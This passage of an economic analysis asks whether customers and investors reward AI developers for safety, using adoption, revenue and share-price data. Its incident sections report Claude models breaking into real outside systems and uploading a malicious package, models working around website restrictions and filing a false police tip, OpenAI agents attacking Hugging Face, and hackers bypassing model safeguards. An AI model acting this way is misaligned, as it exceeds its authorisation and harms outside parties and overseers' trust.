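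Customers might also have welcomed the revision. A promise to stop protects the public, but a company that has built its software on Claude could have to wait for a better model while its competitors use OpenAI's. The revision made that less likely. Anthropic also weakened the policy openly, so a buyer who cares only about dependability had no reason to leave.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

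On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to demand that the company bar all non-Americans, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed but complied, which it could do only by withdrawing both models from everyone. Both models became available again on July 1.

The reported reason for the order was that hackers could easily get past Fable's safeguards and reach abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos. Anthropic had not refused anyone on principle this time. Buyers could conclude from the news that the models were extraordinarily powerful, that the safeguards were weak, or both, so if sales had jumped, it would have been hard to credit the gain to safety.

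Kharazian predicted that the episode would probably help Anthropic, if it had any effect. In Ramp's figures, Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, less than in May, while OpenAI was flat. Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in July. These figures show no sign that the episode helped or harmed Anthropic.

The test was weak because few companies had time to start using Fable before it became unavailable. 董静 reports that where Ramp could identify the model, businesses were spending mainly on versions of Opus, which stayed on sale throughout.

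Sales of Fable after its return are more informative. The brief ban had made Fable famous, but most customers still bought something cheaper. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, in which Opus 4.8 took 28.0% and Fable 5 took 8.0%. In a separate sample, Ramp found that Fable earned about three-quarters as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time.

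### The break-ins and the website incidents

Anthropic's own failures began to come to light on July 30, and by September 9 it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

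Anthropic made a second disclosure on October 9. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July a small model, Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

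The victims in these cases were outsiders, and no customer lost files or money, so a buyer who cared only about harm to itself could have ignored them. But a company that gives Claude access to its systems might reasonably worry about a model that breaks into other people's systems when its instructions are ambiguous. If customers pay for dependability, at least a few should have hesitated.

Adoption of Anthropic's products weakened after the first disclosures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that Anthropic gained only about a third of a point in August. Kharazian's figures for October imply that its share was about 43.7% in September, a tenth of a point lower than in August. OpenAI gained about 0.8 points in September, and the share of businesses that paid for any AI rose by 0.66 points. September was the only month of the year in which Anthropic's share didn't grow, so if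 the disclosures lost it customers, they most likely did so then.

OpenAI's releases explain the September figures at least as well. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 and matched Anthropic's best model at a much lower cost per task. The appeals court also ruled on the supply-chain designation that month. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points, as much as in July, while OpenAI's figure did not change. If buyers had been leaving because of Claude's conduct, we would expect the October disclosure, which involved government websites and the police, to have driven away more of them.

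Meanwhile, some of the largest customers were expanding their business with Anthropic. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported on August 28 that Salesforce was putting its entire customer-management system inside Claude. Such a deal takes longer than four weeks to negotiate, so Salesforce had probably decided before the first disclosure, but it went ahead with the announcement when it could have postponed it.

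Customers who wanted to punish Anthropic also had no obviously safer alternative in OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The same newsletter reported that METR and Redwood Research had found that attack to be worse than people first thought. When two suppliers have the same kind of accident in the same summer, each may keep its customers even if buyers care a great deal about safety. The break-ins therefore test whether buyers would give up AI agents or move to a smaller supplier, which is a bigger step than switching from Claude to ChatGPT.

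### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Revenue was less encouraging than adoption because its growth slowed. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, whereas second-quarter revenue had been about two and a half times the first quarter's. Revenue rose by roughly $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. SaaStr described the dollar growth as having stalled.

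Anthropic's revenue appears to have almost stopped growing after July, within weeks of the first break-in disclosure. Willison cites a Financial Times report that put revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. If the July figure is right, revenue in August and September averaged only about $67 billion a year. The July figure could be off by a few billion dollars, because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and a company can calculate an annual rate in ways that don't match its accounts.

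Four other things happened in the same weeks, and each would have slowed revenue by itself.

By early September, the average price of a million tokens on Ramp had fallen 41% from its March peak, to 68 cents. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, which would account for about a third of the shortfall between the $6.9 billion and the $5.2 billion. Businesses had also told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for all their staff. In October, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) still listed cheap, capable models among the forces pushing spending down.

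OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in the first part of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, after the release of GPT-5.6. Rike and Buchanan put its revenue for the whole quarter at $10 billion. In Ramp's adoption figures, Anthropic gained more than OpenAI in both July and August, although Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, took Ramp's August data as a sign of a shift toward OpenAI. OpenAI's recovery came more from increased spending by its customers than from an increase in their number.

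Mowshowitz blames the weak quarter on customers' complaints about several of Anthropic's products and on OpenAI's Astra, and does not list the break-ins as a cause. Astra can explain weak sales only in September, because OpenAI released it with four weeks of the quarter left.

The dip in spending also came in summer, as both Ramp and Mowshowitz mention. Ramp points out that many engineers take August off, and that it has seen similar dips around November and December. Engineers are the heaviest users of Claude, so their holidays should affect Anthropic more than a company with a large consumer business, like OpenAI.

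SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated digest of a TechCrunch story, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers grew 1.5% over August and September, compared with 42% in July. A slowdown in total spending suggests causes shared across AI developers, such as prices and holidays. But Anthropic and OpenAI together receive most of that money, so a sharp fall at Anthropic alone would also lower the total.

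Where customers moved their spending is better evidence. Any ground Anthropic lost went to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Concern about Claude's break-ins would have given buyers little reason to choose GPT-5.6, so those who switched more likely wanted a cheaper model of similar quality. The break-ins may have made some sales harder, but the other explanations are enough to account for the quarter.

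October's figures also suggest that customers were not reducing their use of Anthropic's models, even though it disclosed the website incidents that month. Spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 0.5% and spending on OpenAI's by 2.1%, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. If Anthropic's prices fell by as much as the average, its customers used about 27% more tokens.

### Grok's growth through its scandals

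SpaceXAI can be compared with Anthropic because its Grok models have had worse publicity than Claude and the company has never marketed itself as cautious. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. Around the start of 2026, users got it to produce sexualised images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

Businesses kept signing up with xAI. Ramp describes the company's gain of 0.94 points in July 2026 as its fastest growth since July 2025, so the month of the Hitler posts was one of its best. xAI also released Grok 4, a much stronger model, in July 2025. The company's share rose from about 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October 2026.

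Anthropic's business adoption rose at a record rate in March, after it refused to help with mass surveillance. Another developer's adoption also rose quickly after its chatbot praised Hitler. The simplest explanation for both increases is that each developer had a strong product that was already attracting customers. Anyone who credits the refusal for Anthropic's growth would need to explain why the other developer's growth had a different kind of cause.

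Grok may still have lost sales because of its scandals. They happened mostly in a consumer product, and a company that bought Grok for programming may have thought them irrelevant. Ramp's figures also would not show a buyer who had ruled out Grok in 2025 as a lost customer. Adoption was only 4% a year later, so there could be many such buyers. The growth shows that a developer with a bad reputation for safety can still win business customers, but we can't tell from it how many more a better reputation would have won.

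### How large a loss these figures could hide

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has visibly lost business customers because of a safety lapse. The strength of this evidence depends on how large a loss would have to be before anyone could see it.

Kharazian found in January that about 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both Anthropic and OpenAI. With a share of about 44%, Anthropic therefore has to replace nearly 1.8 points of adoption every month to keep its share steady. If a scandal raised cancellations from 4% to 5%, its share would end the month less than half a point lower than otherwise. Nobody could pick out a drop that small, because the monthly change varied between −0.1 and +1.4 points from June to October for many reasons. To be noticeable, a shortfall would have to be roughly 1.25 points, or twice the typical variation, which would mean an extra 3% of Anthropic's customers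 leaving in a single month. September's shortfall was a little too small to meet this test, at about one point below the average of the previous three months.

A customer can also punish a developer by spending less without cancelling. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any payment in a month counts as adoption, so a firm that cut its spending on Claude from $100,000 a month to $100 would not show up as a loss. Many firms could easily make such a cut. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Buyers are evidently willing to switch, so their staying after the break-ins is more informative than it would be if they had been unable to leave.

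Spending figures would in principle show such a cut, but they are less stable. Ramp first put July's spending by the top 1% of firms at about $7,400 per employee, then raised it to $7,976 as more transactions came in. August's figure was $7,205, which is 9.7% below the revised July figure but 2.6% below the original. A change of several per cent may therefore appear or disappear when Ramp updates its data.

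The data may leave out the biggest contracts. When Ramp reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that its large projects were "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). The objection is only partly fair, because Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments. But if a bank paid for Claude through its Amazon bill and decided after the break-ins to use less of it, the bank would not show up as a lost customer of Anthropic. Financial reports would eventually show a large loss of this kind, but not the reason for it.

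The October figures also come too early to show every customer who decided to leave. Many companies need weeks or months to replace a model, so some that decided to leave in October would still have been paying in November. Others may be waiting for a contract to end. The winter figures will be a better test of how the website incidents affected sales, unless a new model affects sales too, which seems likely in this market.

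A loss of customers too small to show up in sales figures could still matter to Anthropic. At the third quarter's pace, 3% of its revenue is about $2 billion a year, of which at most $1.7 billion is margin. Anthropic would be foolish to skip a $50 million testing programme if the decision were certain to become public and to drive away 3% of its customers for good. But the same loss would not deter it from dropping precautions if doing so saved $5 billion a year.

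## Whether investors pay for a safety reputation

A shareholder buys a claim on all of a company's future profits, so investors might react to a safety lapse even if it reduces sales too little to show up in Ramp's monthly figures. They might also value a developer's caution for reasons that have little to do with its customers.

### How a reputation could raise a company's value

Investors often value a company by estimating the cash it will produce and discounting that cash for delay and risk. If a company will produce C next year, the amount grows at a rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r, the company is worth

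C / (r − g).

A company that will generate $9 billion in cash next year, growing 3% a year after that, is worth $100 billion to investors who require a 12% return. If a reputation for safety brought in enough customers to raise the company's cash flow by 5%, the company would be worth $105 billion. A reputation that attracted good researchers for lower pay could have the same effect by reducing costs.

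Investors might also think a careful developer less likely to be ruined by an accident or a government ban. If h is the chance of ruin each year, the value becomes

C(1 − h) / (r − g + h(1 + g)).

The company is worth about $80 billion with a 2% chance of ruin each year, and about $89 billion with a 1% chance. Investors should therefore pay 11% more for a developer they believe has halved the risk. The calculation leaves out any damage to outsiders that the company doesn't have to pay for.

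Finally, some investors might accept a lower return from a company whose mission they support. If all investors accepted a return of 11.5% instead of 12%, the company would be worth $106 billion. A few such investors would have much less effect, because other shareholders would sell to them as soon as the price rose above what the profits justified.

A fall in a developer's share price after a safety lapse mostly reflects the future sales investors expect it to lose, so most of the fall is not an additional loss. It still gives the developer more reason to be careful if its managers own shares or it needs to raise money, and AI developers need to raise a great deal.

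### The first backers

Anthropic's earliest investors included people who cared about its mission. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, which the company announced in May 2021. Tallinn co-founded Skype and two organisations that study threats to human survival. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy funds AI safety research, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers.

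These investors' other giving is good evidence that they cared about safety, but it doesn't show that they paid more for Anthropic's shares than a profit-seeking investor would have. They may have expected both to do good and to make money. The two rounds came to only $704 million, about 0.6% of the $118 billion in private funding that Forge's *Anthropic stock* records. Mission-minded investors may have mattered a great deal to Anthropic's existence, because early money can decide whether a company survives, but they can't explain its price in 2026.

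### The May funding round and the flotation

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Forge lists $41.29 billion of this as "Series H-1" and names Altimeter, Amazon, Baillie Gifford and Brookfield among the investors. Most are ordinary investment firms, and Amazon has commercial reasons to invest because it sells Anthropic computing power and resells Claude.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest flotation in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in a separate private sale of $26 billion at the same price. All three supply Anthropic with chips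 or computing power, so they too had reasons to invest that were unrelated to its reputation.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50. They closed that day 17% above the offer price, although the Nasdaq index fell 2.25% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026)). The day before, a group of scientists had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement evidently did not keep investors away, but the share price might have been higher without it.

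If distrust had lowered the share price even slightly, it would have been expensive for the existing owners, who would have given up a larger part of the company to raise the same money. Raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share takes about 980 million shares. At a price 10% lower, it would have taken 109 million more.

### Value per dollar of revenue

If investors paid a premium for safety, we would expect them to pay more per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI, after accounting for growth and costs. Rolfes (2026) made this comparison in *Anthropic*, a June analysis for the research firm PitchBook. He divided each company's valuation by its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

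Revenue in the November rows is each company's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI's valuation dates from two weeks before Anthropic's flotation and comes from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue comes from *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) and matches the figure from Rike and Buchanan. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

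| Date and company | Value | Annualized revenue | Value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | $20.50 |
| June, OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | $26–34 |
| November, Anthropic at the offer price | $1,500 billion | $67.2 billion | $22 |
| November, OpenAI | $1,250 billion | $40 billion | $31 |

On both dates investors paid less for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's, although growth and losses alone would have justified paying more. Both companies' revenue grew by roughly half in the third quarter, but Anthropic's had grown much faster over the previous year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, or about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about 3 cents at Anthropic.

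The apparent discount may come from accounting. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Rolfes estimates that without that share, and without revenue from Amazon and Google themselves, Anthropic's annualized revenue in June would have been $25 billion to $35 billion. Investors would then have been paying $28 to $39 per dollar of revenue, at least as much as for OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures are uncertain too. In October, its annualized revenue turned out to be about $50 billion, $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). On that figure, investors were paying $25 per dollar of revenue in November.

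OpenAI's valuation is also less reliable because its shares don't trade publicly. A few investors set the price in a private round, often for shares that give them extra protection if the company fails, and the headline valuation applies that price to every share. Anthropic's ratio changed a lot once its shares traded publicly. It was about $26 at the end of the first day and $29 on November 30, so any comparison with OpenAI depends heavily on the date.

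Revenue growth explains most of the increase in Anthropic's value between May and November. Its value rose by about 56% and its annualized revenue by about 43%, so investors were paying about 9% more per dollar of revenue. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and the website incidents during those months. If the disclosures lowered the price investors would pay, other factors raised it by more.

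Estimates of Anthropic's value also vary too much to reveal a modest safety premium. Rolfes calculated that a value of $965 billion requires $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash (what remains after all costs and investment) in 2030, if growth then falls to 3% and investors want a 12% return. With $135 billion of free cash, the company would be worth $135 billion / (12% − 3%), or $1.5 trillion, in 2030, which is about $953 billion today when discounted by four years at 12%. To generate that much cash, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, at least seven times its level in June.

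If investors accepted a return of 11.5% instead of 12% because of Anthropic's reputation, the same calculation would give about $1,028 billion, or 8% more. But Rolfes's central estimate ranged from $550 billion to $875 billion, and the research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. Nobody could detect an 8% premium among estimates that far apart.

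### What PitchBook's score rewards

Rolfes also gave each company a score for the quality of its business. Anthropic got 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. The score has five parts, and safety is not one of them. Anthropic's was

The overall score of 8.2 is a weighted average of five scores: capital efficiency (6.5, weighted 20%), revenue quality (9.2, weighted 25%), compute independence (8.0, weighted 15%), governance (8.0, weighted 20%) and durability of its advantage (9.0, weighted 20%).

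Safety could still affect the score indirectly, for example if customers stayed with Anthropic because they trusted it. But Rolfes attributes their loyalty mainly to how deeply they have built Claude Code into their software and compliance procedures. He argues that a benchmark lead lasts six to twelve months and that switching costs last longer. Investors who follow this reasoning are paying for customers who would find it hard to leave. Such customers make a developer more valuable to its shareholders but weaken its incentive to keep its promises.

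Rolfes treated Anthropic's mission mostly as a source of uncertainty. He called the company's legal duties to the public a "structural risk" and thought the governance score could fall to 5.5 once the prospectus appeared, which would have lowered the total score to 7.7. He also listed a structure that concentrated votes in the founders' hands as one reason for investors to hold fewer shares, and the prospectus later described such a structure.

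The comparison also included SSI (Safe Superintelligence), which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever started solely to build a safe superintelligence. It had no revenue, scored 2.3 and was worth $32 billion. A mission that put safety before products did not deter its investors. But they may have been paying for Sutskever's record as a researcher, and might have paid as much if he had never mentioned safety.

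### What Anthropic tells shareholders about the cost of safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it could lose enterprise customers if they stop seeing it as safe, but it also describes safety as a burden. It warns of political backlash and says that delaying releases could slow its gains in capability compared with its rivals'. It adds that its public statements about danger "may be used against us in litigation".

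That last warning comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). The risk section takes up almost 30% of the filing, and Chakravorti points out that it treats harm to the public as something that might cost Anthropic money. He wants a second document that assesses the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. A prospectus normally omits this because its purpose is to inform people buying shares.

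Shareholders have little power to make Anthropic less cautious. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Contrary Research explains that the directors may put the mission first. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and generally choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder questions.

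Investors nevertheless paid more than the proposed range for shares with weak control rights in a company that may legally sacrifice profit. They probably expected such sacrifices to be small, or thought growth would outweigh them. The arrangement could also protect the public, because the trustees could replace directors who neglected safety. Investors who expected this protection to reduce profits would pay less for the shares, so a low price could indicate that the safeguards were real.

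### Staff and the split with the safety movement

Kahn's report on Meta's offers suggests that Anthropic's mission helped it keep researchers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) adds that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many were effective altruists. These early employees joined when Anthropic was small and its shares might have become worthless, so their choice is fairly good evidence that the mission mattered to them.

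It is now harder to tell why people stay. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic could be giving its roughly 5,000 employees $500 million to $1.5 billion in shares every quarter, or $100,000 to $300,000 each, so even a researcher with no interest in safety has a reason to remain. A better test will come as employees become free to sell. If those who joined for the mission keep working after they have cashed in and others leave, the others had been staying for the money.

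The reputation has also weakened among the kind of people Anthropic once recruited. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety. On the day of the flotation, he joined more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters in a protest calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, who used to research safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees said that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to preserve its culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and still wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

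These accounts don't show how many people have left or turned down jobs, and Adler's acquaintances are unlikely to be typical of the engineers Anthropic now hires. But a public split makes it more believable that staff would resign over a lapse. That risk would have affected the flotation only if investors expected enough resignations to slow the next model, and the demand for shares suggests that most did not.

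### What the share price can reveal

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can use event studies, the method behind the earlier research on polluters and false accounts. An event study compares a share's return after some news with the return that the wider market would have led investors to expect. The usual formulas are

expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

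Researchers estimate a and b from months of ordinary trading before the news. If b is 2, the share tends to move by 2% in the same direction when the market moves by 1%. If a is zero and the market falls by 1%, the share would be expected to fall by 2%. If it fell by 5% instead, the abnormal return would be −3%. Researchers would attribute that extra 3% fall to the news, provided nothing else happened to the company at the same time.

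Anthropic had traded for only 11 days by December 4, far too few to estimate a and b well. Its share price had also swung sharply for reasons that had little to do with safety. On the second day, the shares were at one point down more than 10% amid a wider fall in AI shares (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). They fell below the offer price on November 24, which Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, linked to a new Nvidia-backed rival and an analyst's warning. Three days later they rose 11%, while the Nasdaq gained 2.3%.

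On November 30 Dario Amodei published a proposal for federal oversight of AI, with mandatory testing, audits and limits on how fast developers may advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45, up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%. An earlier EconoTimes article, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), gave the closing price as $102.32, but it was published hours before trading ended.

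If a is zero, the abnormal return was 14.4% with b at 1 and 13.0% with b at 2. This is weak evidence that investors liked the proposal, because the shares were already recovering fast. With b at 1, the previous trading day's abnormal return was 8.7%, without any comparable news about safety. Investors who did welcome the plan may also have done so because they expected new rules to burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, rather than because they valued caution.

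On December 4, the press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI faced a formal European Union investigation over AI agents that had escaped from tests. Anthropic's shares fell that day, but the fall began before this news. The shares were already down 7% at 10:07 a.m. in New York, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026), a market flash from a Chinese financial site. The same site reported the investigation at 1:02 p.m. (东方财富网's *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026)). Investors had other worries that morning. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and Nvidia lost nearly 8% that day. Researchers with minute-by-minute prices could exclude most of the earlier fall by comparing Anthropic's shares just before and after the investigation was reported.

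We cannot separate the effect of any safety news since the flotation from everything else that moved the share price, and only a very large effect would have been visible. If abnormal returns of 8% are typical for the shares, which is plausible from these first weeks, a single event would have to move the price by about 16% to stand out, or $240 billion at the offer price. A safety lapse could have cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion without being statistically distinguishable from an ordinary bad day.

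The test will improve as the share price becomes less volatile and more events accumulate. Averaging over many events cancels out much of the unrelated movement, which let Karpoff and colleagues measure losses of under 2% from 478 environmental violations. With typical daily movements of 8%, researchers would need 64 similar and independent events to reduce the margin of error to about 2%, or 16 if the typical movement fell to 4%. Even then, an event study would measure only reactions to surprises. Investors already knew about the weakened scaling policy and the summer's break-ins when they bought the shares at $83, so the price can no longer fall on that news.
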